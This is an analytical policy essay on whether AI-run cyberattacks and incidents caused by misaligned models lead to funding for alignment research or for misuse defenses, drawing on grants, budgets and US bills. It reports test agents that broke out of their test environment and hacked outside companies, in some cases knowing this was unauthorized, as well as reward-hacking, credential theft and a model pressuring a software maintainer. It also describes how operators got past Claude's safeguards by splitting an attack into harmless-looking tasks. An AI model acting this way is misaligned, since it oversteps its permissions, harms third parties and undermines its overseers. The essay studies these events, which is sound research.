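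Two incidents would be good tests of whether spending depends on who owns the hacked network. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records on about 22 million people from a federal agency. If ownership matters as much as SolarWinds suggests, money to protect federal networks should have followed. In 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a payment processor, disrupted medical care across the country. The harm was visible and the victim was private, so if the Colonial pattern held, the attack should have led to new rules for health companies and little new federal money. Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025), in *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, examined the attack alongside SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline and concluded that the United States still had no lead agency for such attacks.

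To show whether AI makes any difference, the sample would also have to pair AI-run attacks with ordinary intrusions of similar size from the same years.

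## Do attacks by people pay for misuse defenses rather than alignment research?

This section tests the claim that after an attack by people, funders pay for protection against human attackers, while alignment research gains little funding or even loses some.

Spending on misuse defenses hurts alignment research only if it takes money, staff or attention that alignment researchers would otherwise have had. If it doesn't, and a government spends $100 million on network security after an attack and nothing on alignment research, alignment researchers gain little but are no worse off than before.

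### Why an attack would favor misuse defenses

News of an attack usually focuses on the people behind it, which suggests defending against them. In October 2026, software flaws called PHP2Shell pushed government websites across Europe offline. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reaction of Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that AI brings new ways of exploiting such weaknesses to "those who'd do us harm", and "so we need to padlock our systems." Securing systems is a sensible response to human attackers, but a problem described this way doesn't call for research on how developers train their models.

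Defenses against misuse are also available to buy. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots using advanced AI models in government cyber defense had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. Officials can publicize that number, whereas a study of whether a model would deceive its developers may take years and still be inconclusive.

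Money for stopping intruders goes to agencies that already do that work, such as CISA in the United States. Their staff know how to buy sensors and warn companies, but most have never had to judge a proposal for alignment research. Few governments have an agency as ready to fund alignment research as NIAID was to fund biodefense research in 2001.

Some of the preference for security is older than the attacks. In February 2025, six months before Anthropic described the data extortion case, British ministers updated Parliament on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Their statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime, so the government had reason to prefer misuse defenses even without an attack.

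### What Anthropic changed after its cases

Anthropic is a useful test because it works on both misuse defenses and alignment research, and could have responded to the attacks with either. The table lists the changes Anthropic announced with the espionage case and those Guru and colleagues described in June 2026, drawing on the 832 banned accounts. The right-hand column gives a judgement on whether each measure could also help if a model misbehaved without an attacker.

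| Change | Use against a model acting on its own |
|---|---|
| Better classifiers for suspicious cyber activity | Some, if the model starts breaking into systems |
| Prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks early | Some |
| New methods for investigating large, distributed operations | Little |
| Automatic blocking of requests for ransomware or mass data theft | Little, because nobody may have requested the harm |
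| A program that lets verified defenders continue with risky work | None |
| Signals for long chains of autonomous actions | Considerable |
| Study of a model's hacking skills before wide release | Some |

Every item on the list is a misuse defense, and none is research into Claude's own aims. Anthropic responded similarly to the September 2026 cases. For each, it wrote that it had used the lessons to strengthen its safeguards and had shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

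The list may leave out changes made by other teams. Anthropic's threat investigators belong to its Safeguards organization, which works on misuse, so they would naturally report their own department's fixes. Another team could have changed how it trains Claude because of the attacks, even if no threat report included the change.

In the espionage case, the operators got around Claude's training by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Training a model to notice that it is doing part of a larger crime would probably draw on some of the same methods as alignment research. But a model that could detect every dishonest customer could still pursue aims that its developer never intended.

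Misuse defense and alignment research also share some tools. Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had extended its "probe detections" to cover more signs of dangerous activity. In AI research, a probe is usually a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity instead of its text. Alignment researchers use probes to look for deception, so if Anthropic means the same technique, money spent on catching hackers may improve a tool for studying models.

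### Government money for alignment research

The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for which the British government has published fairly clear figures. The fund's scope is narrow. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try.

No AI-run attack can explain why the UK's AI alignment fund exists. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported its launch on July 30, 2025, about six weeks before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund started with £15 million.

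By February 2026, three months after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, the total had grown to £27 million. Almost half of the increase came from OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million according to Business Today, 2026). In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), ministers and OpenAI gave three reasons for the research: public trust, wider adoption of AI, and keeping more autonomous systems under control. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. Nobody in the announcement mentioned a cyberattack, although the timing would fit one as the trigger.

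OpenAI also said it chose this fund because the institute already had a grant-making process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

The fund's future is less certain. In February, the government promised a second round for that summer. The AI Security Institute later closed applications and wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. New security priorities could explain the change, but so could a staff shortage or a decision to fund the same research another way.

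Britain's October 2026 budget package shows how a government divides a larger sum. The table lists the security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new AI laboratory and medicines against dangerous diseases | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| A center that uses AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |
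| National Cyber Shield, which uses AI agents for defense | £60 million |

The institute's £120 million is the only part of the £415 million that seems likely to include alignment research. HM Treasury said the money would pay for research, tests of new AI systems and technical standards, but gave no figure for alignment. Even if all of it went to alignment research, cyber defense would receive £10 million more. The actual difference is probably much larger, since the institute has many other things to test.

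Whether an attack by people led to the package is less clear. HM Treasury referred in general terms to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The PHP2Shell flaws can't have had much influence, because governments don't usually assemble a package of more than £600 million in a week. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package both to cyber risks and to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. So the package is good evidence of how a worried government spends money, but weaker evidence that an attack would lead it to spend that way.

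The White House called for funding similar to Britain's a week before the Alignment Project began, according to Transformer. That call also came before the first disclosed AI-run attack. The federal budget items after the espionage campaign did not include alignment research. Some federal science grants may support it under broader names, which would make the amount hard to find, but no US agency has publicly tied such a grant to an attack.

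### Money from foundations and companies

Much larger sums come from Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The figures below are from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). "Fieldbuilding" means training people and helping start new organizations.

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
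| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the annual total had kept growing at the 2025 rate, it would have reached about $733 million in 2026. The expected 2026 total is at least $267 million higher than that, which is the kind of jump a trigger should produce.

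But Coefficient Giving gave reasons for the jump other than attacks by people. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than before, perhaps within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organizations to be ready to use the donors' money well.

The AI-run attacks and the grants may have a common cause in better coding agents. The spies and criminals used coding agents, and the rise of agentic coding was one of the developments that shortened the grantmaker's AI timelines. That is more likely than the attacks having brought in the large amount of AI safety money that followed them.

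Coefficient Giving has not published how the total divides between misuse and alignment. The grants it chose to describe in its post lean toward alignment. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. More than $70 million over two years is for Redwood Research, which studies how models fake good behavior and how to keep untrusted models under control. Together, these two grants equal a little under a quarter of $1 billion. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. However, a foundation may choose its most impressive grants for such a post, so these can't be assumed to represent the rest.

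The OpenAI Foundation puts misuse and alignment into one program. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants in four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the third is mainly alignment research, and the Foundation gave no figure for it. The much larger sums in the same post are even less informative about the split. The Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over the next year across several programs, and $25 billion in the years ahead in resilience and curing diseases.

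Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, also described changing his mind. OpenAI's early team believed that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment. Zaremba still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". He changed his mind mainly because AI was spreading through the whole of society. He also warned that AI's ability to write code could threaten critical infrastructure "in the wrong hands", but he cited no particular attack.

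The largest safety commitment OpenAI has announced is for cyber defense. On September 3, 2026, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. That is more than 130 times the $7.5 million it gave to the Alignment Project. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because subsidized access to its own models costs OpenAI less than the advertised value, while the $7.5 million was a grant. It also leaves out what OpenAI spends on its own alignment researchers.

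OpenAI made the $1 billion promise amid growing concern about AI-enabled attacks and scrutiny of the company after its own agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Attacks by people were at least part of the background to that promise, but no similar connection is visible for the $7.5 million.

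OpenAI's smaller programs can support either misuse defenses or alignment research. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that a new fellowship's priorities included "agentic oversight", which covers research on supervising AI agents, and "high-severity misuse domains", which covers the most harmful things people might do with AI. Until OpenAI publishes the projects, outsiders can't tell which kind of work gets more of the money.

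The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a shared AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023, long before the espionage campaign. The group meant the fund mainly for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which informs both misuse defenses and alignment research. The companies almost certainly spend much more than this on safety internally. Zaremba wrote that AI companies were investing "substantial resources" in model safety but gave no amount.

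These funders rarely cite attacks by people as a reason for funding alignment research. That supports the milder half of the claim, that alignment research gains little from such attacks.

### Could the response to attacks take something away?

Alignment researchers do not appear to have organized anything like the microbiologists' open letter of 2005. Their public complaint has been that their field is neglected. At the launch of the Alignment Project, Geoffrey Irving, then the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time". He said this before the disclosed attacks, so he could not have been complaining about the response to them.

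The argument that misuse defenses crowd out alignment research therefore depends mostly on how budgets and hiring work. Alignment research can most easily lose money where it shares a budget with misuse research. If another attack on hospitals led the OpenAI Foundation to give more of a fixed $130 million to cybersecurity, less would remain for model safety. The same could happen inside the AI Security Institute, even though its total budget is rising.

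Staff may be a more serious constraint. Coefficient Giving wrote that its employees' time was the main limit on its impact, and that AI safety and biosecurity had more promising projects than people to work on them. A new cyber program could therefore harm alignment research without reducing its budget, by hiring the few people who know how to test and monitor AI agents.

The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, but some of their time goes to testing models' cyber abilities, which leaves less for alignment research. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that these tests showed the length of cyber tasks the leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

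Cyber defense and alignment research probably compete for fewer staff than this suggests, because most cyber defense jobs are for network specialists rather than AI researchers. In the most visible move so far, Irving stayed in alignment research, leaving government to lead Resolution, whose $160 million grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. His departure might help explain why the institute did not run a second round, though neither side has said so. Richer alignment organizations may be at least as likely as cyber agencies to take alignment researchers away from government.

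### Attention can spread from attacks to control

Attacks by people could also draw attention either toward misalignment or away from it. For example, on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a British parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If attention to criminals crowded out attention to misalignment, the committee's discussion should have stayed on network security.

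*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of an exchange in which Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, asked Burnham how Britain would defend itself against AI-enabled attacks and what it would do about AI systems that advance faster than anyone can keep them safe. Burnham addressed both in the same answer. He said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that humans had to remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles, the first of which was that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.

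Burnham argued for control partly by citing the attacks as a sign that something was changing. He relied more on a letter he had just received, in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Byrne had also already linked the attacks to control when asking the question. The answer shows that a politician can move from attacks to alignment when an expert body connects the two, though perhaps Burnham would not have done so otherwise. He did not announce any funding in that answer.

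### Where misuse defenses and alignment research overlap

The British government had begun to treat the two problems together some weeks earlier. On October 12, 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would consider extending a cybersecurity bill for essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, to cover the risk of AI systems escaping human oversight. They would also look at how organizations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

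It makes sense to combine responses to misuse and to misbehaving models. A hospital that finds an unfamiliar AI agent copying its records won't know at first whether a criminal sent it or it went beyond its instructions. In either case, the hospital needs to stop the agent and call someone. A system for reporting criminal attacks would therefore also collect cases of misbehaving models, as long as the form asked what the agent had been told to do. Those cases would give alignment researchers evidence from outside the laboratory that companies might otherwise never disclose.

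Monitoring overlaps in the same way, and so does research on the Alignment Project's first question, which is how to stop dangerous actions that an AI system attempts. A barrier that stops an agent from deleting a database works whether the idea came from the agent or its user. Tests of hacking ability also serve both purposes, because they help a developer judge what a criminal could do with a model and what the model could do by itself.

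The overlap is much smaller for the second question, how to design systems that don't try in the first place. A monitor records what an agent did, but it can't easily show whether the agent behaved well because of its aims or because it had noticed the monitor. The Straits Times reported that the AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. Spending more on the current methods to defend against criminals would not supply that proof.

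A new label can also make the overlap look larger than it is, as the 88 percent figure did for biodefense. An agency could count a whole network security program as alignment research because one of its teams monitors AI agents.

### Growth of the whole budget

The best evidence against crowding out is how quickly money for AI safety has grown. Coefficient Giving's AI total is on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024. Its biosecurity grants, which are partly a defense against misuse, have already grown fivefold over the same period, with part of 2026 still to go. If one had been taking much money from the other, they probably would not have grown at such similar rates.

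This argument has the same weakness as NIAID's reply to the microbiologists, because total funding can grow while funding for one field shrinks. Coefficient Giving's AI figure includes security and fieldbuilding, so funding for theoretical alignment research, for example, could in principle have stayed flat while the rest grew. The $160 million for Resolution makes that unlikely for alignment research as a whole.

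Coefficient Giving does not depend on Congress or a national budget, and it is free to ignore the news. Its growth shows that attacks have not stopped private money from reaching alignment research, but it is weak evidence of how a government department would divide a fixed sum. Britain's canceled or postponed second round is the only visible case of possible crowding out in public funding, and no published source connects it with the cyber money.

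The evidence so far is consistent with spending in response to attacks going mostly to work other than alignment research. It does not show that alignment research has lost funding as a result.

### An illustrative calculation

Whether alignment research gains or loses from a particular attack depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that an attack triggers D dollars of new spending. A share *a* goes directly to alignment research, and a share *o* goes to misuse defenses that are also useful for alignment. The response also draws away money or staff time that alignment research would otherwise have had, and the value of this loss equals a share *c* of D. The net gain for alignment research is:

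D × (*a* + *o* − *c*)

The following numbers are invented. Let D be $100 million, *a* 2 percent and *o* 10 percent, so alignment research gets $2 million directly and $10 million worth of useful overlap. If the response draws $5 million (5 percent of D) away from alignment research, the net gain is $7 million. If it draws away 15 percent, alignment research ends up $3 million worse off despite the $2 million in new money.

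The break-even point is where *c* equals *a* plus *o*, which is 12 percent in this example. A larger response doesn't change that point, but it increases the gain or loss in proportion. With the same shares, raising the response from $100 million to $1 billion turns the $3 million loss into a $30 million loss.

The result depends heavily on how much spending one counts as overlap. If only half of the $10 million in shared tools is useful for alignment research, *o* falls to 5 percent.

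| Useful overlap (*o*) | Net gain if *c* is 5 percent | Net gain if *c* is 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $7 million | −$3 million |
| 5 percent | $2 million | −$8 million |

In both rows, the direct share *a* matters least, although it is the easiest to find in a budget. To estimate *o*, a funder would have to ask alignment researchers which of the new monitoring tools and incident reports they used. To estimate *c*, it would need to know where the new cyber programs' staff had worked before and which alignment projects lost people or grants as a result. The AI Security Institute and the OpenAI Foundation could supply some of this information by publishing their spending on misuse and alignment separately, before and after the next large attack.

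## Do incidents caused by the models themselves pay for alignment research?

If attacks by people lead funders to pay for misuse defenses, incidents without a human attacker should do more to raise funding for alignment research. Disclosures made between July 21 and August 4, 2026 offer a way to check this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each reported that AI models under test had taken unauthorized actions on other people's computer systems.

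### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents already had a correct answer but wrongly believed that the grader would require more, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

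METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in an incident that lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

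The known damage was limited. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models, public datasets or the software it distributes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Gizchina's *Hugging Face CEO Demands $100 Million in Compute to OpenAI* (2026). The figure is not an estimate of the damage, and neither company has said whether OpenAI agreed.

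This was a clear case of misalignment. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorized, but did it anyway. Others refused to take part. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded elaborate cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in this test.

### Anthropic's and the institute's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the access.

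In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online. The software ran on 15 real systems and gave the model a security company's credentials. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

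Anthropic had told all three models that they were in a simulation, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This judgment could affect spending, since an operational failure is a reason to fund safer test facilities, while an alignment failure is a reason to fund research on the models. Anthropic's explanation fits the research model well, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and continued the attack.

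The AI Security Institute's incident is harder to explain as a mistake about what was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model took unauthorized actions. In its October follow-up, the institute said the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. No harm resulted. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model was no less likely to attack.

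### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress responded to the Hugging Face breach much faster than it had to the espionage campaign. On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to:

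- keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down;
- report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it;
- obey emergency orders from the department, which could include a complete shutdown.

A developer that broke the rules could pay fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill provides no money for research, and its only other dollar amounts are thresholds that determine which companies and incidents it covers.

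It also provides no money for CISA, the agency that would enforce it. CISA is already short of money and staff, and it would have to write the rules within 90 days, publish voluntary standards and check that developers had obeyed shutdown orders.

The breach cannot have inspired the bill's first draft, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. Lieu also argued for the bill by pointing to an episode in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Officials were worried about people misusing those models, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards. The breach most likely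 drew attention to a proposal that was nearly ready, as the pipeline shutdown may have done for the 2021 grant program.

The early draft may also explain why it is unclear whether the bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, the incident that made the bill famous. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. But the bill also applies to systems that a developer offers to others, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage.

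### The Stop Rogue AI Act and other proposals

The second main bill is the Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored by Representative Josh Gottheimer and his Republican colleague Mike Lawler. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) described it on September 3, and the sponsors announced its introduction on September 9. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which supports the bill, called it the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, possibly an earlier title.

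Rep. Josh Gottheimer's bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and stopping AI agents on an organization's network. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply them when buying and using agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident but mentions no research money.

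Less than two weeks later, Gottheimer responded to the attacks on water utilities with the AI Cyber Defense Act, which does offer money. The likely reason is that small utilities can't afford the tools they need, whereas AI developers and large companies can pay to control their own agents.

The main proposals had reached these stages by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Main remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
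| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Shutdown powers and incident reports | In the Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Disclosure of risks, independent reviews and incident reports | Introduced in July; a sponsor outlined changes on November 19 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (House) | Security standards for agents | Introduced, with no reported vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | A kill switch | Blocked on September 16 |

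The FRONTIER Act also began earlier, as a draft that its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published in June. The Senate bill came from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that he asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can stop. Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* that Paul, another Republican, objected.

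On the day of Paul's objection, ten House members wrote to their leaders calling the incidents "warning shots". They wanted votes on bills about oversight, security and transparency, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's subpoenaed the company.

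The Kill Switch Act has the best prospects of the four, at least after January. House Democrats will control the chamber in the new Congress, and on November 18 they elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Lieu wants the act passed before the new Congress begins. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will have to be reintroduced.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. The caucus has no power to spend money. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the founders cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and planned to promote bills and arrange briefings by outside experts.

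In its one-page summary, however, the caucus warns that "threat actors" are using AI to find and exploit flaws in software. This describes misuse, whereas the caucus's founders had pointed to models that acted without an attacker. The founders may have wanted to cover both problems, but the summary suggests that incidents caused by the models themselves don't automatically lead politicians to think about how developers train them.

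None of these measures would fund alignment research directly, though some could lead developers to spend more on it. A company that risks heavy fines for losing control of a model has a reason to make the model more reliable. But it has a stronger reason to build the off switch the law would require, which is probably cheaper and certainly easier for an inspector to check.

### Money from governments and foundations

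Britain came closest to providing new public money for alignment research after the incidents, when its October budget package included £120 million for the AI Security Institute. But the government has not published how much of that is for alignment, and the incidents were only one possible reason for the package.

The institute already had a way to spend more on alignment quickly through its Alignment Project, which had supported more than 60 research projects in its first round with grants of up to £1 million each. But in an undated notice, the institute called a similar program unlikely in 2026. Officials may have made that decision before July, and if so, the incidents have not visibly changed their minds. OpenAI had praised the large pool of proposals, so a shortage of fundable ones is unlikely to be the reason for the decision.

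In the United States, no federal agency has publicly tied a grant for alignment research to the incidents.

Coefficient Giving's large AI commitment fits the timing better, since it came in August, a month after the breach, but the foundation did not list the breach among its reasons. It was also already the main supporter of Redwood Research, which investigated the breach with METR. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put Redwood's grant at $36 million and reported that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies going public. If that is right, those listings may increase alignment budgets more than any incident does in the next few years.

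The largest sum that anyone has linked to the breach was promised for defenses against misuse. OpenAI promised $1 billion to defenders of essential services six weeks after the disclosure, though there was also concern about attacks by people at the time. Still, if incidents without a human attacker reliably steered money to alignment research, it would be surprising for the largest promise to go to network security.

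### What the laboratories changed

Alignment research gained most clearly inside OpenAI. The company paused training for two weeks and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Its largest planned training run of the kind that had produced the problem was still on hold in late August.

Much of the new work was on security and monitoring, but some of it addressed the models' behavior directly. OpenAI said it was:

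- rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, and judging how they complete a task as well as whether they do;
- training agents to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents;
- training agents to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

OpenAI described this as accelerating work it had already begun. The incident still counts as a trigger, and OpenAI explicitly cited it. OpenAI also called for "sustained investment" in alignment and control. But it published no figure, and it attributed some of the changes to its forthcoming Astra model's abilities. Moving staff also takes them away from other projects, at least at first.

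Anthropic's largest published change was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also assigned researchers who normally build new models to safeguards and security, and paused some training while it improved its monitoring. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the 150 transfers would be worth $60 million a year, more than the entire first round of the Alignment Project (about $36 million).

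However, Fortune (2026) reported that the transfers of engineers began in April. Anthropic did not find its three incidents until July 24, so they cannot have prompted the decision to start. The release of Mythos Preview that April is a likelier cause. The engineers also moved to security and related work, so few of their salaries count as spending on alignment research. Anthropic promised more training to correct the behavior of Mythos 5, but again gave no figure.

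### Comparison with the espionage case

| | Espionage campaign | Incidents during testing |
|---|---|---|
| First disclosure of responsibility | November 13, 2025, by Anthropic | July 21, 2026, by OpenAI |
| First closely related bill | AI Cyber Defense Act, after 312 days | AI Kill Switch Act, after 2 days |
| Main remedies discussed in Congress | Information sharing, network defense and export controls | Shutdown powers, incident reports and standards for agents |
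| New federal money | None identified | None identified |
| Developer's own response | Better detection of misuse | Training pauses, monitoring and alignment training |

The gap between 312 days and two days exaggerates the difference. Attacks on water systems inspired the first bill, and Lieu had a draft of the second before the disclosure. The Stop Rogue AI Act is a fairer comparison because its sponsors had time to write it in response. It became public 44 days after OpenAI's disclosure, still much faster than 312 days.

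The kind of incident seems to have affected whom politicians wanted to control. After the espionage campaign, politicians talked mostly about foreign hackers and their target networks. After the Hugging Face breach, they proposed rules for AI developers and for companies that use agents. Federal spending on alignment research did not visibly change after either incident.

This fits the pattern after the Colonial Pipeline attack, when the government made pipeline companies pay for their own protection. OpenAI owned the models that broke into Hugging Face and could afford to fix them. Lawmakers had little reason to use public money for a problem they could order a rich company to solve.

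But the two cases also differ in the evidence available. Hugging Face was a named victim that had detected the attack on its own, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and METR and Redwood examined what the models did. The espionage campaign's victims were unnamed, and outsiders couldn't inspect the evidence. Congress might have moved just as fast on an equally well-documented attack by people.

### Were these incidents a fair test?

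A sceptic could object that everyone treated the incidents as security breaches, so they are weak evidence of how funders respond to misalignment. OpenAI's first announcement supports this objection. It called the breach a "security incident" and an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026), and most of the company's immediate remedies were security measures. OpenAI later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" and only afterwards as the result of misaligned strategies.

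That first description may have influenced the response, but it can't explain all of it. The Kill Switch Act's definitions are largely about misalignment. They cover a model that resists shutdown, hides its abilities or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. The Act still provides for shutdown powers rather than research. By the time of the September letter and the November caucus, OpenAI had also published its longer account, which called for investment in alignment.

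The objection is stronger in another respect, because the developers had asked all these models to hack something and the harm was also hacking. Security remedies were a natural response. An agent that secretly sabotaged its own company's research, or misled thousands of customers without anyone intending it, would better test whether such incidents pay for alignment research, because a better firewall would not fix the problem.

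It is also hard to tell which incident caused which response. Anthropic looked for its cases because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the institute reported its own less than a week after Anthropic did. Axios reported that Meta disclosed similar behavior in the weeks after the breach. Lieu said on August 6 that the continuing hacks made the bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). When studying spending, it makes sense to treat the testing incidents as one shock with several parts. The effect of that shock is harder to separate from the effect of attacks by people, because the water attacks and Anthropic's September threat report came in the same period. Gottheimer's press release mentions Hugging Face in the same sentence as "other autonomous cyberattacks".

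The other difficulty is that fewer than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, much of it during an election season. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the chance to pass anything before the midterms had essentially gone. Congress would have had to act remarkably quickly to appropriate money for alignment research in that time.

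A funding proposal could have come by now. The White House asked for a huge increase in biodefense research within four months of the first anthrax diagnosis, but nobody in Washington has made a comparable request for alignment research since July. This is only moderate evidence that AI incidents don't lead to alignment funding, because the anthrax letters killed people and these incidents did not. The president's next budget request, normally due in February 2027, will be the first that officials could prepare with the Hugging Face breach in mind.
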